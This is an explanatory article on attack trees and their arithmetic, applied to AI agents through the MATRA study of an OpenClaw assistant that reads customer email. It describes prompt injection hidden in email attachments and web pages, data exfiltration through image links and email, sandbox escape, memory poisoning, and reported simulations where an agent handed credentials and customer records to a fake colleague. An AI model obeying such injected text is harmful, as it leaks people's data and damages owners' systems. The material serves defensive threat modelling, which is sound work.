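# Attack trees for AI systems: breaking down an attacker's goal and deciding what to test

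## What an attack tree is and how its AND and OR nodes are calculated

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. The goal is at the top, with the different ways of reaching it below. The analyst breaks each of these down in turn, stopping at single steps that need no further breakdown. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the method widely known in the late 1990s, and *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) lists nuclear control systems, smart grids and railway control among the method's later uses. Attackers can get into a system built around a language model through the user's messages, documents and web pages, connected tools or the supplier. No test covers all of these routes, so the people planning a test can use the tree to choose what to include.

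Attack trees are part of threat modelling, the practice of working out what a system must protect, from whom, and by which routes someone could attack it. The written result is a threat model. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) begins by arguing that "security" has little meaning until one adds "from whom?" and "for how long?". Schneier's later book *Secrets and Lies* describes a homeowner who fits alarms to the doors and windows, only for a burglar to break in by a route where the alarms make no difference. The alarms were good, but the homeowner had not considered enough routes.

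### The safe

The root of an attack tree is the attacker's goal, and a leaf is a single step that the analyst does not break down further. The nodes between the root and the leaves are subgoals. An attacker reaches an OR node by succeeding at any one of its children, and an AND node only by succeeding at all of them. An attack path is a set of leaves that together are enough to reach the root.

In Schneier's example, the root is "open the safe", and there are four ways to do it: pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for a faulty installation so that the safe opens easily later. The root is an OR node because any one of these is enough. Learning the combination is still too general for a burglar to act on, so Schneier breaks it down into finding the combination written down or getting it from someone who knows it. The burglar can get it from someone by bribery,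 blackmail, threats or eavesdropping. Eavesdropping is the only AND node in the tree, because the burglar has to listen in on a conversation and somebody has to state the combination during it.

The values in the table below come mostly from Schneier (1998), *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, a patent filed in 1996 that contains the same tree in outline form. The costs of bribery and threats are swapped between the patent and the 1999 article, and the table follows the article for the possibility and cost of those two leaves. Schneier warns that all the numbers are for illustration. The columns are also inconsistent, since picking the lock is impossible in one and has a 70 per cent chance of success in another.

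| Leaf | Possible? | Special equipment? | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the lock | no | yes | $30,000 | 70% |
| Cut the safe open | yes | yes | $10,000 | 80% |
| Arrange a faulty installation | no | no | $100,000 | 15% |
| Find the combination written down | no | no | $75,000 | 30% |
| Bribe someone who knows it | yes | no | $20,000 | 25% |
| Blackmail someone who knows it | no | no | $100,000 | 15% |
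| Threaten someone who knows it | no | no | $60,000 | 15% |
| Eavesdrop: listen to the conversation | yes | yes | $20,000 | 60% |
| Eavesdrop: get someone to state the combination | no | no | $40,000 | 20% |

### Possible or impossible

The simplest calculation uses only the first column of values. An OR node is possible if at least one child is possible, and an AND node is possible only if every child is. The analyst works upward from the leaves. Eavesdropping is an AND node, and it is impossible because the attacker can listen but can't get someone to state the combination. Getting the combination from someone who knows it is an OR node, and it is possible because bribery is. Learning the combination is therefore possible, and so is opening the safe.

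Tracing the possible nodes back down the tree gives the two attacks the owner has to defend against, cutting and bribery. Any attribute with two values, such as legal or illegal, intrusive or not, and with or without special equipment, can be calculated up the tree in a similar way.

### Cost, and what a dearer bribe buys

For cost, an OR node takes the value of its cheapest child, since the attacker needs only one, and an AND node takes the sum of its children, since the attacker has to pay for all of them. Eavesdropping is an AND node, so it costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. The cheapest way to get the combination from someone is bribery, at $20,000, which is also cheaper than finding it written down, at $75,000. At the root, learning the combination costs $20,000, picking the lock $30,000, cutting the safe open $10,000 and the faulty installation $100,000, so the cheapest attack is to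 cut the safe open.

Schneier says the tree must be combined with some knowledge of the attacker, because different parts of it are relevant to different attackers. Bored graduate students will usually not bribe or blackmail anyone, while organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and may accept the risk of prison. He therefore looks for the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment. This rules out cutting and lock-picking. It also rules out eavesdropping, because listening needs equipment and an AND node requires all of its children. The cheapest remaining attack is bribery, at $20,000.

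Suppose the owner now pays the person who knows the combination a better salary, so that a successful bribe would cost $80,000. The cheapest attack then rises only to $60,000, the cost of threatening that person ("presumably to hire the thugs to do the threatening", as Schneier puts it). Raising the cost of a bribe above $60,000 gives the owner no further protection, because the attacker can switch to threats. If the owner also prevented threats, the cheapest attack would rise to $75,000, the cost of finding the combination written down. Neither measure affects a burglar who owns cutting equipment, because cutting the safe open still costs $10,000.

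As in the example, defending the cheapest child of any OR node raises the attacker's minimum cost by at most the gap between that child and the next cheapest. An AND node is easier to defend because blocking any one step stops the whole attack.

### Probability

Probabilities need more care. If the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one does not change the chances at another, then for children with success chances p₁ to pₙ:

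AND node: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR node: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The second formula multiplies the chances that each attempt fails, which gives the chance that they all fail, and subtracts the result from one. With the figures in the table, the probability that eavesdropping succeeds is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The probability of getting the combination from someone is 1 − (0.75 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.88), or about 0.52. The probability of learning the combination by either route is 1 − (0.70 × 0.48), or about 0.67. At the root, the probability is 1 − (0.33 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.85), or about 0.98.

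The 98 per cent chance of losing the contents assumes that a burglar tries every attack in the tree, one after another, without being interrupted. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) distinguishes this total probability from the probability of the single attack most likely to succeed, for which an OR node takes the maximum of its children. For the safe, that probability is 80 per cent, the chance that cutting works.

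In the patent, Schneier also distinguishes between the chance that an attack succeeds and the chance that an attacker attempts it. He gives separate figures for attempts, which add up to 100 per cent under each OR node. For example, 30 per cent of attackers try the lock, 30 per cent cut the safe open and 25 per cent go after the combination. A burglar who makes one attempt, chosen in those proportions, succeeds about 53 per cent of the time. The root of the same tree can therefore carry 98, 80 or 53 per cent with no error of arithmetic, and such a probability is hard to use unless the analyst states which kind of burglar it assumes.

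### When two trees are the same tree

Schneier explained attack trees by example. His examples are enough for drawing a tree, but not for determining when two differently drawn trees are equivalent or which quantities an analyst can safely calculate from the leaves upward. Mauw and Oostdijk settled much of this in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005) by formally defining what an attack tree means. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) reports that most research on attack-tree calculation still follows them.

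They treat a tree as a set of attacks, each of which is a collection of leaves. A leaf stands for one attack, consisting of that leaf alone. An OR node stands for all the attacks of its children. For an AND node, the analyst joins one attack from each child, in every possible way. In the safe example, nine leaves yield eight attacks: seven consist of a single leaf each, and one consists of both listening and getting someone to state the combination.

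Two trees are equivalent when they stand for the same set of attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk show that two rewriting rules are enough to get from any tree to any equivalent one:

- An AND node directly under another AND node can dissolve into its parent. One analyst divides spying on a password into "prepare the victim" (approach, make small talk) and "observe the keystrokes". Another divides it into "approach the victim" and "collect the password" (make small talk, observe the keystrokes). Both trees reduce to the same three steps.
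- An AND node with an OR node under it can split into separate attacks. In their free-lunch example a diner orders a meal AND leaves without paying, either through the bathroom window OR by just running. That makes two attacks, both of which begin with ordering.

Applying these rules repeatedly turns any attack tree into a list of attacks, and each tree has exactly one such list. The intermediate nodes organize the attacks and help people think and find things, but they reflect how the analyst approached the work. If a tester reports covering three branches out of four, that figure therefore depends partly on how the analyst drew the tree, so a count of attacks is a better measure of coverage.

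Even counting the attacks in a tree can go wrong. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents, one per threat, generate attack trees from a description of the software, using the same AND and OR nodes as Schneier. The paper formally defines every path from the root to a leaf as a complete attack scenario. By that definition, the safe tree would have nine scenarios, but two of them are halves of the eavesdropping attack, and neither half opens the safe on its own.

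The formal reading also shows which values an analyst can reliably calculate upward from the leaves. Equivalent trees get the same value if the order and grouping of children do not matter and if the AND operation distributes over the OR operation. The cost of an attack meets these conditions. For example, adding $5 to the cheaper of two options gives the same result as adding $5 to both and then taking the cheaper. The budget for defending against every attack does not meet them. To stop one attack, the defender blocks its cheapest step, and to stop all attacks, the defender adds up those costs. Suppose that in the free-lunch case it costs $5 to prevent ordering without payment, $3 to bar the window and $3 to guard the door. On the tree as drawn, blocking both exits costs $6 and blocking the order costs $5, so the budget is $5. On the flattened list there are two attacks, each of which the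 restaurant can stop for $3, so the budget is $6 even though the attacks are the same. An analyst can therefore compute the cost of an attack in a single pass up the tree, but cannot, in general, compute the cost of the defence that way.

Mauw and Oostdijk deliberately leave out time. Their attacks are unordered collections, so a tree in which order matters needs another kind of node, the sequential AND, whose children must succeed in a given order. In *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees* (2019), Mantel and Probst raised the deeper objection that the formal reading covers the leaves and the logic but not the goal at the root. It doesn't establish that someone who carries out the listed steps has opened the safe. Mantel and Probst identify three choices that anyone defining success has to make: whether other events may occur between the attacker's steps, whether the goal must stay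 achieved or only hold for a moment, and how sure one must be that the attack caused the result. Anyone who tests a system from outside also makes these choices, usually without writing them down.

### One leaf under two branches

The calculations so far assumed that each leaf has one parent. In real trees a leaf often has more than one, because a single step can help the attacker in several places. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg give an example in which an attacker who wants to get into an office must pass a turnstile AND go through a secured door. At the turnstile the attacker can distract the guard and jump over, for $30, or use a forged badge, for $100. At the door the attacker can follow an employee in, for $80, or use the same forged badge.

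The upward calculation gives $30 for the turnstile, $80 for the door and $110 for the root. But a single forged badge, at $100, opens both. The calculation misses this cheaper attack because it treats each branch separately and counts the cost of the badge in both. That would be right if each barrier needed a new badge, so the analyst has to decide before calculating whether the diagram means one reusable badge or two separate ones. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example with a larger relative gap, in which the upward method gives a cost of 4 and the true minimum is 2.

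The error is worse with probabilities, because the formulas assume independence. In the same office, suppose that forging a badge works half the time and each of the other two steps works one time in five. The upward method gives the attacker a 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6 chance of passing each barrier, and the AND node at the root a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But the barriers aren't independent, because one forged badge defeats both. Half the time the forgery works and the attacker passes both barriers. In the other half, the attacker needs both the distraction and the employee, which both work with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The real probability of success is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52.

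The upward method can also overestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose two alternative routes both need the same stolen password, and each has one further step of its own. If all three steps have a 50 per cent chance of success, the upward method gives 44 per cent, but the correct figure is 37.5 per cent. Underestimating the chance is more dangerous because it makes a system look safer than it is. Designers of AI systems can easily make this mistake, since two safeguards that depend on the same language model may well fail on the same input.

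On a small tree, we can do as we just did and consider separately the case where the shared step works and the case where it fails. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues automate this with binary decision diagrams, which go through the leaves in a fixed order and branch on success or failure at each. The diagrams can grow exponentially with the number of leaves. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also prove that finding even the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist for every case. Some quantities are easier to calculate, such as whether an attack is possible and the minimum skill an attacker needs, because counting the same leaf twice does not change them.

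### Fault trees, threat trees and the NSA

Reliability engineers already knew the shared-leaf problem from fault trees, which use the same AND and OR logic to break down the failure of a machine or plant into combinations of component failures. Mauw and Oostdijk trace attack trees back to this work and cite a 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook*. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg treat a fault tree as an attack tree in which nature is the attacker. The patent has a similar remark, with entropy as the attacker.

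The analogy is limited because an attacker, unlike a failing pump, can study the system and choose where to do the most damage. Past failure rates can therefore mislead analysts who assign them to the leaves of an attack tree. Many analysts prefer to compare the money, skill and equipment an attack requires with what a given attacker has.

Security engineers had their own version before Schneier. Jonathan Weiss of Bell Laboratories developed threat trees for AT&T's work on federal command and control systems, and Edward Amoroso discussed them in a 1994 textbook. Schneier claims in *Secrets and Lies* to have invented the attack tree. Amenaza, which sells attack-tree software, notes in *Attack Tree Origins* that a 1998 paper by Schneier and three others came from a working group sponsored by the US National Security Agency, and infers that the intelligence agencies had been using the idea for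 some time. The inference is plausible, but it rests on how long classified research usually takes to become public.

### Drawing a tree

Schneier's method for making a tree is to identify the possible goals, give each its own tree, think of every attack on each goal, and repeat this down the tree. Shostack (2014) gives a fuller, six-step procedure in *Threat Modeling*, a handbook for software developers.

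1. Decide on a representation: a drawing or an indented outline, and a convention for AND and OR. Most trees consist mainly of OR nodes, and Shostack advises newcomers to use only those.
2. Create the root. It can be a component of the system or an attacker's goal, and he recommends a goal or some high-impact action.
3. Create the subnodes, by brainstorming or from a ready-made division. One such division is physical access, subverting software and subverting a person. Another follows a product through design, production, distribution, use and disposal.
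4. Consider completeness, by going to each node and asking whether the thing could happen in another way. Lists of known attacks and the published literature help here.
5. Prune. Where the system already prevents an attack, or the attack duplicates another, mark the node and leave it in place, so that later readers can see that somebody considered it.
6. Check the presentation. A tree or subtree should fit on one page.

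The first step causes more trouble than expected. Shostack prints an outline for attacking voting equipment that lists "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" one under the other, without showing whether the attacker needs both or just one. An AND node multiplies chances and an OR node accumulates them, so confusing the two changes every number above that node. Under his fifth step, a node marked impossible is an assumption that the team may choose to test.

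Shostack also describes how a team built a large set of attack trees about American elections. The team collected threats from the literature and from brainstorming, then tried to sort them into a tree in a facilitated group session. That failed, and individuals did the sorting instead. Shostack concludes that a tree may need a single author or a very close-knit team, and he is wary of trees drawn by consensus.

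Building an attack tree can reveal unexpected weaknesses. Schneier's second example is PGP, an email encryption program whose users worried about the length of their keys. In his tree, breaking the encryption was among the least attractive attacks. Recording the victim's keystrokes or tampering with the program on the victim's disk was far easier. The PGP tree can also be reused as a branch in the tree for any larger system that uses PGP, so the next analyst does not have to start over.

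### No tree is provably complete

It is hard to know when an attack tree is complete, because nobody knows how many children a node should have. Shostack asks whether a finished tree for a safe includes pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and hitting it with a hammer. If it does not, the safe has probably not been built to withstand that attack. Asking how someone could open a safe without the combination may or may not bring the attack to mind.

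Schneier concedes that there is always a chance of a forgotten attack, "but you'll get better with time". He recommends giving the tree to someone else, having that person add whatever is missing, and repeating this, possibly over several months. This surely finds attacks, but no number of reviewers can show that none are left. The patent also gives some OR nodes an extra child labelled "unknown attack". An analyst who has spent only an afternoon on the tree should give that child a low cost, and one who has searched for months can give it a high one. The number is a guess about the analyst's own thoroughness, but others can see it in the diagram and dispute it.

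The objection matters less for some uses of a tree than for others. Omitting an alternative under an OR node can make the calculated minimum cost too high or the calculated risk too low, but never the reverse. If the leaf values are right and each listed attack works, the true cheapest attack costs no more than the value at the root. A tree can therefore show that a system is weak, but it cannot show that a system is strong, however thoroughly the listed leaves are tested.

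### Terms for AI systems

Attack trees for AI assistants use the same nodes and arithmetic but have different leaves. Many of these leaves concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up documents and gives them to the language model along with the user's question. The collection it searches is called the corpus, and adding documents to it is called ingestion. Anyone who can add a document to the corpus can get their own text into the model's input.

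Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads, so the attacker never needs to talk to the assistant. The attacker's goal is often exfiltration, which means moving data out of the system to the attacker.

A black-box test uses only a system's inputs and outputs, without the model's weights (the numbers set during training), training data or code. White-box access means access to the weights and to the model's internal activations while it runs. A buyer without white-box access may have to rely on a contractual control, an enforceable promise from the supplier such as notice of changes or a right to audit.

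The scope of a test is the written decision on which components, entry points and attacker abilities it covers. Shostack notes that attack trees tend to turn up problems of the kind "there's no way for us to fix that". For example, the maker of a word processor can do little about a thief who chills a computer's memory chips and pulls them out. Testers can leave such a leaf out of scope but keep it on the tree, marked as untested.

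## A personal assistant that reads customer email: the OpenClaw tree

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer. The owner sends it instructions through a messaging app, and a language model carries them out by running shell commands, editing files, browsing the web and sending messages. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) drew attack trees for a software developer who also lets OpenClaw read and answer customer email. MATRA (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment) is a method for turning a description of an AI system into scored risks. The analyst maps the system, rates the possible harms, draws a tree for each one and scores the trees.

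### The system and its boundaries

The study models a developer who runs a small online booking platform alone. The developer sends the agent requests over Telegram, such as to check the latest sign-ups or find out why a customer is getting errors, and an email plugin lets the agent handle support messages. The agent's working folder holds the platform's source code and a file with the credentials for the live database, which the agent can query from the shell. The website, payment system and reporting dashboard all depend on the same database.

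Van hamme and colleagues begin with a data flow diagram. It shows the parts of the system, the data that moves between them and the trust boundaries, where data crosses from a less trusted part into a more trusted one. The gateway, at the centre, is a process that connects the messaging apps, the language model and the tools. Shell commands and file operations can run in a sandbox, in this case a Docker container with no network connection. The tool that sends email and Telegram messages runs in the gateway, outside the container.

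OpenClaw's documentation supports the main features of this diagram. According to *The trust boundary*, the gateway manages the messaging connections. Sandboxing is off by default, so shell commands run on the gateway's machine without the user's approval. The study also places the web browser outside the container, although OpenClaw supports a sandboxed browser with Docker. The trees therefore fit one configuration, and a developer who changes these settings has to check the diagram again.

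### Rating the harm first

The diagram yields seven assets: API credentials, messaging accounts, workspace files, the agent's memory, the agent application, the database, and the platform's customers. The customers are on the list because an attacker who controls the agent could send them phishing messages in the developer's name.

For each asset, the analyst rates how badly it would hurt the business if someone read the data (a loss of confidentiality), changed it (integrity) or made it unavailable (availability). The rating is Low if recovery is quick, Moderate if it takes effort and extra resources, and High if it is slow or perhaps impossible.

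This gives nine impact scenarios, and each becomes the root of a tree. Starting from harm keeps the number of trees manageable. MATRA uses catalogues of known attacks only to add branches to a tree, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether every attack in them matters to this business. The drawback is that a harm missing from the nine scenarios gets no tree.

Eight of the nine scenarios have High impact, and the ninth, poisoning the agent's memory, has Moderate impact. Because the impact ratings vary so little, the developer has to decide what to fix first almost entirely by likelihood.

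The analyst also decides who might cause the harm, and keeps only those with a motive and a way in. Van hamme and colleagues keep four threat sources: a malicious customer with low technical ability, a competitor with moderate ability, an opportunistic outsider whose ability is between the two, and accidents. They include accidents because the agent acts without asking for confirmation, so it can do serious damage without an attacker.

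### The customer-data tree

In the scenario that the study follows most closely, a malicious customer tries to obtain other customers' personal data and booking records. The root is an AND node with two children, which MATRA calls objectives. Under each is a set of alternatives:

- Make the model follow the customer's instructions (OR)
  - directly, with instructions in the text of a message
  - indirectly, with instructions hidden in an attachment to a support email
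- Move the data out of the system (OR)
  - upload it with a shell command
  - send it by email
  - put it in the address of an image in a Telegram reply, which the app fetches automatically
  - put it in the address of a link in a Telegram reply, which the developer has to click

In the attachment attack that Van hamme and colleagues describe, the customer sends a support email, and the agent opens it as part of its job. The agent then follows instructions in the hidden text to look up customer records and send them out by one of the four routes. It does all of this in a single turn, so the developer has no chance to step in. The image route also needs no action from the developer, because the link is fetched automatically. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used this kind of link.

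As described, the attack also requires the agent to look up other customers' records, but this step is not one of the tree's two objectives. As we saw with the safe, blocking any one child of an AND node stops the whole attack, so leaving out a child can mean missing a useful defence. Here the developer could give the agent a database account that shows only the records of the customer who wrote in. Adding "read other customers' records" as a third objective would give that control a place in the tree.

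### From ratings to a score

The analyst scores each route in two steps. The first compares the attacker's ability with the skill the route requires, which gives the capability fit. An attacker of low ability has a High fit for an easy route, a Moderate fit for a moderately hard one and a Low fit for a hard one. The second step estimates how likely the route is to succeed against the existing controls, and a route with no controls against it counts as High. A table then combines the two ratings into one likelihood:

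| Capability fit | Low chance against controls | Moderate chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Next, the analyst takes the highest likelihood within each objective, because the attacker will choose the easiest route. Across objectives the analyst takes the lowest of these values, because every objective has to succeed and the hardest one holds the attacker back. With Low, Moderate and High counting as 1, 2 and 3, the risk is this likelihood multiplied by the impact:

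Risk = (lowest, across objectives, of the highest likelihood within each) × impact

A score of 9 is Very High, 6 is High, 3 or 4 is Moderate, 2 is Low and 1 is Very Low. In the customer-data scenario without a sandbox, both objectives have at least one route rated High, so the lower of their two ratings is High, or 3. The impact is also 3, and multiplying the two gives a risk of 9, which is Very High.

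A scenario with High impact can score only 3, 6 or 9, whatever controls are in place. The 3s below are therefore the lowest possible scores for these scenarios, and they are still labeled "Moderate".

### Why the sandbox leaves the score at 9

Suppose the developer turns on the Docker sandbox and cuts off its network. The shell command can no longer upload anything, so that route becomes unlikely to succeed. But the messaging tool runs outside the container and can still send email. The agent's Telegram replies also leave through the gateway, so the image route is unaffected. The link route is slightly harder for the attacker because someone has to click the link. The highest value under exfiltration is still High, and the risk stays at 9.

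To lower the score, the developer must also close the remaining routes. Van hamme and colleagues propose two controls in addition to the sandbox. An allow-list limits which addresses the agent can email, and output sanitisation removes or rewrites web addresses containing encoded data before a reply reaches Telegram. With every exfiltration route at Low, the lowest value across the two objectives is Low, and the risk falls to 1 × 3 = 3.

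The chance of manipulating the model remains High throughout, because the agent has to read customer email to do its job and attackers who adapt to a filter can often get past it. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that developers should rely mainly on limiting what the agent can do after an injection succeeds. Their tree supports this for the customer-data scenario, since the only improvement comes from the exfiltration branch. One control is rarely enough there, because closing three of four alternatives under an OR node does not lower the score if the fourth is High.

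The final risk of 3 depends on how much skill the exfiltration routes require. The combination table rates a route with a High fit and a Low chance against the controls as Moderate, which would give a risk of 6. For the risk to be 3, exfiltration has to be at least moderately difficult for a customer of low ability. But Van hamme and colleagues also say that the attack takes no technical sophistication beyond writing a convincing message containing instructions. If the exfiltration routes are that easy, their tables give a risk of 6 even with all three controls in place.

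The allow-list is also harder to use than the score suggests. The attacker in this scenario is a customer, so a list of all known customers would include the attacker's address, and the agent could send the stolen records in an ordinary reply. A list that excluded customers would stop the agent from answering support email. The developer could approve each drafted reply before the agent sends it, but this would make the agent less convenient.

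The agent runs its database queries from the shell, but a sandbox container with no network ordinarily couldn't reach a database on another machine. Van hamme and colleagues assume that the database stays reachable, since the tool would otherwise be useless. A developer who makes a network exception for the database has to check that an upload command can't use the same exception. The Low rating for the upload route depends on this, so it is a good candidate for testing.

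### Two ways to damage the database

Two other trees concern the same database, one for its availability and one for its integrity. In the first, the attacker is a competitor who puts instructions in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent follows them and runs a query that requires a huge amount of computation. The study's example query pairs every booking with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings, the result would have ten billion rows, and producing them could take down the platform for every customer.

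The root is again an AND node. The competitor has to manipulate the model, and the query has to use enough resources to disrupt the service. Both objectives are High by default, so the risk is 9. The proposed controls are a time limit on each query, a cost estimate before the query runs and a cap on the number of connections. Van hamme and colleagues rate the second objective Low with these controls, which reduces the risk to 3. As before, the tables give Low for a competitor of moderate ability only if the attack counts as high-skill, which is strange because the expensive query is one line of database code. Otherwise the risk is 6.

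The integrity tree has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid command but leaves out the condition that bookings be unpaid, so it cancels paid bookings too. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment system tries to refund completed transactions, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

This tree has the same AND structure. The model has to make a mistake, and the mistaken command has to change the data. If the command has a syntax error or only reads from the database, the records are safe. For accidents, the analyst replaces capability fit with the chance that the event happens by itself, and that chance caps the result. Van hamme and colleagues rate the mistake Moderate and the harmful change High, because the agent can write to the database freely. The lower value is Moderate, so the risk is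 2 × 3 = 6.

Without the upper limit, the combination table would turn a Moderate chance of a mistake with no controls against it into High, and the scenario would score 9 instead of 6. The study's impact table rates deliberate corruption of the database High and accidental corruption only Moderate. MATRA gives each scenario the highest impact rating across all threat sources, so this one is rated High. With the rating for accidents, it would score 4.

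The proposed control is a read-only database account. It makes the harmful change unlikely and brings the risk to 3, even though the model makes as many mistakes as before. However, the agent can no longer cancel unpaid bookings. If the developer still wants it to do such work, the study's alternative is to hold each change until a person confirms it. The read-only account also helps only if the agent has no other way to change the database, but the credentials for the live database are in a file in its working folder. The developer would have to move them or replace them with read-only ones.

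The network sandbox doesn't help with either scenario, because the damage happens inside a database the agent is supposed to use. The query limits don't prevent a mistaken cancellation, which may be a quick command that takes little compute. Drawing separate trees for the availability and integrity of one asset makes this gap visible, whereas a single tree for "attack the database" could easily hide it.

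The accidental branch also needs a different kind of test. A tester would give the agent many ordinary requests and check the commands it writes. Testing only with attacks, such as the malicious emails a tester would write for the customer-data tree, would never reach this branch.

### Checking the scoring rule

Taking the highest likelihood within an objective ignores the number of routes. MATRA uses levels, not probabilities, but the effect is easier to show with probabilities. Suppose an objective has three independent routes, each with a 0.3 chance of success. The highest likelihood is 0.3, but by the formula for OR nodes, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. If 0.3 counts as Moderate, 0.657 might well count as High, and a scenario with High impact could then score 9 instead of 6.

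The gap is smaller if the routes tend to fail together. For example, three ways of injecting instructions into the same model may all depend on the same weakness. If they always succeed or fail together, the combined chance is 0.3, the same as the highest value.

Taking the lowest value across objectives overestimates the attacker's chance of success. If two independent objectives each have a 0.3 chance, the chance of achieving both is 0.09, but the rule gives 0.3. The overestimate is probably smaller for OpenClaw, because a model that has accepted an attacker's first instruction is likely to carry out the rest. This error can partly cancel the underestimate from taking the highest value across routes. If each of the two objectives has three independent routes, each with a 0.3 chance, the chance of achieving both is 0.657 × 0.657, or about 0.43, so the rule's 0.3 is still too low.

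Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, so they look at each tree in two ways. The weakest-link view uses the score, which describes the easiest attack. The full-attack-surface view includes every feasible route and can show that a scenario has many comparable routes, none of which stands out.

The sandbox shows why the second view is useful. It leaves the score at 9 but closes one of the four exfiltration routes, which is progress the score doesn't reflect. The second view only partly answers the objection, though, because Van hamme and colleagues leave a formal way of combining the routes to future work. The method therefore doesn't specify how many Moderate routes are as bad as one High route, and the developer has to judge that by reading the list of routes alongside the score.

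### Expert judgement and test results

All of these likelihoods are expert judgements about one modelled deployment. Van hamme and colleagues try to limit subjectivity by using coarse levels and recording a rating for every node, so that others can check and dispute the ratings. They also suggest improving the ratings with results from attack benchmarks or operational logs. Until somebody does so, the fall from 9 to 3 rests on reasoning about how the controls should work, without measurements to support it.

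*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), from the security company Varonis, describes four phishing simulations against an OpenClaw agent connected to an email inbox. The researchers filled the account with fake company data. They tried two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*. One configuration had standard productivity instructions, and a stricter one told the agent to watch for phishing.

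According to The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys*, the agent caught fake gift-card links and malicious apps that requested access to the account. But when the attacker posed as a colleague, the agent handed over cloud credentials and an export of 247 customers' records without checking who was asking.

This supports the High rating for manipulating the model through email. It also suggests adding a leaf for believable requests from a false sender, which worked without any hidden instructions. An analyst could put this leaf under direct injection, but it needs a different defence. A filter that searches attachments for hidden text would miss a polite request for a customer list, whereas a check on the sender's identity might stop it. Four simulations are too few to estimate how often such requests succeed, so they can justify adding the leaf but not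 giving it a precise value.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites a security audit in which OpenClaw achieved 57 per cent robustness against prompt injection. If this means that 43 per cent of attempts succeed, and attempts are independent, a customer who sends three malicious emails would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.57³, or about 0.81. Real attempts against one model are unlikely to be fully independent, but an attacker can change the wording each time. If an attacker can try a leaf repeatedly with little effort, its rating should include the assumed number of attempts.

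### What the trees may leave out

Van hamme and colleagues accept that their trees are only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues the analyst consults. They argue that the layered structure makes gaps easy to locate, because when someone discovers a new technique, the analyst can see which objectives and harms it affects. This helps the analyst update a tree, but it doesn't help them notice that the tree is already missing something.

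Analysts can look for missing branches in user reports. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) found 162 security-related posts among more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and studied them along with security issues filed on GitHub. They identified 521 instances of 59 types of weakness. The main groups included injection, failures of access control, exposure of sensitive data and unsafe execution of commands. These are reported concerns, so their frequency reflects what users notice and write about. Even so, an analyst could check whether each of the 59 types has a place in the trees.

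Connections between trees are also easy to miss. In one of the nine scenarios, an attacker weakens OpenClaw's security by changing its configuration. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, describes such an attack, in which the attacker turns off user confirmation, breaks out of the isolated environment (the sandbox) and runs commands on the host machine. A successful attack would undermine the customer-data tree's Low rating for uploading data from the shell, because that rating depends on the sandbox staying on. The configuration change therefore belongs in the customer-data tree too, as a first step towards uploading the data. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software rejects attempts by individual tool calls to escape an active sandbox, and a tester could check this directly.

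MITRE also reports that researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious web page to plant instructions in the agent's future prompts, which let an attacker send it new commands later. MATRA rates the impact of poisoned memory as Moderate, making it the only one of the nine scenarios rated below High. But an attacker who can leave lasting instructions could use them to pursue any of the other eight, so the Moderate rating is right only if the analyst counts those consequences elsewhere.

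Another option is a larger automated search. In *ThreatForest*, a system from Amazon Web Services, one agent reads an application's source code and describes the application, and another lists threats. Other agents use this material to draw attack trees, and further agents suggest defences and match the attack steps to a public catalogue of attack techniques. Ordinary programs check the structure of the output, and human experts can correct it at three points. On seven sample applications, the system produced an average of 12 threats and about 240 attack steps per application.

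Three language-model raters scored the output, and a fourth model could confirm or lower their scores but not raise them. The trees scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good, but only 29 per cent of the matches to known techniques were defensible. When the developers had the same model do the whole task in a single call instead of in stages, the trees scored only slightly lower, at 0.59, and contained far fewer steps, 87 on average, but 63 per cent of the technique matches were defensible.

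None of these figures measures how many real attacks the trees missed. The raters judged completeness using the same description of the application that the tree-drawing agents had used. If the first agent overlooked a component, the trees would omit it and the raters would have no reason to lower the score. Human experts review the scores afterwards, but the published numbers don't depend on that review. The developers also didn't measure how often the system invents attacks that don't apply.

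## A hospital assistant: attack trees with defences added

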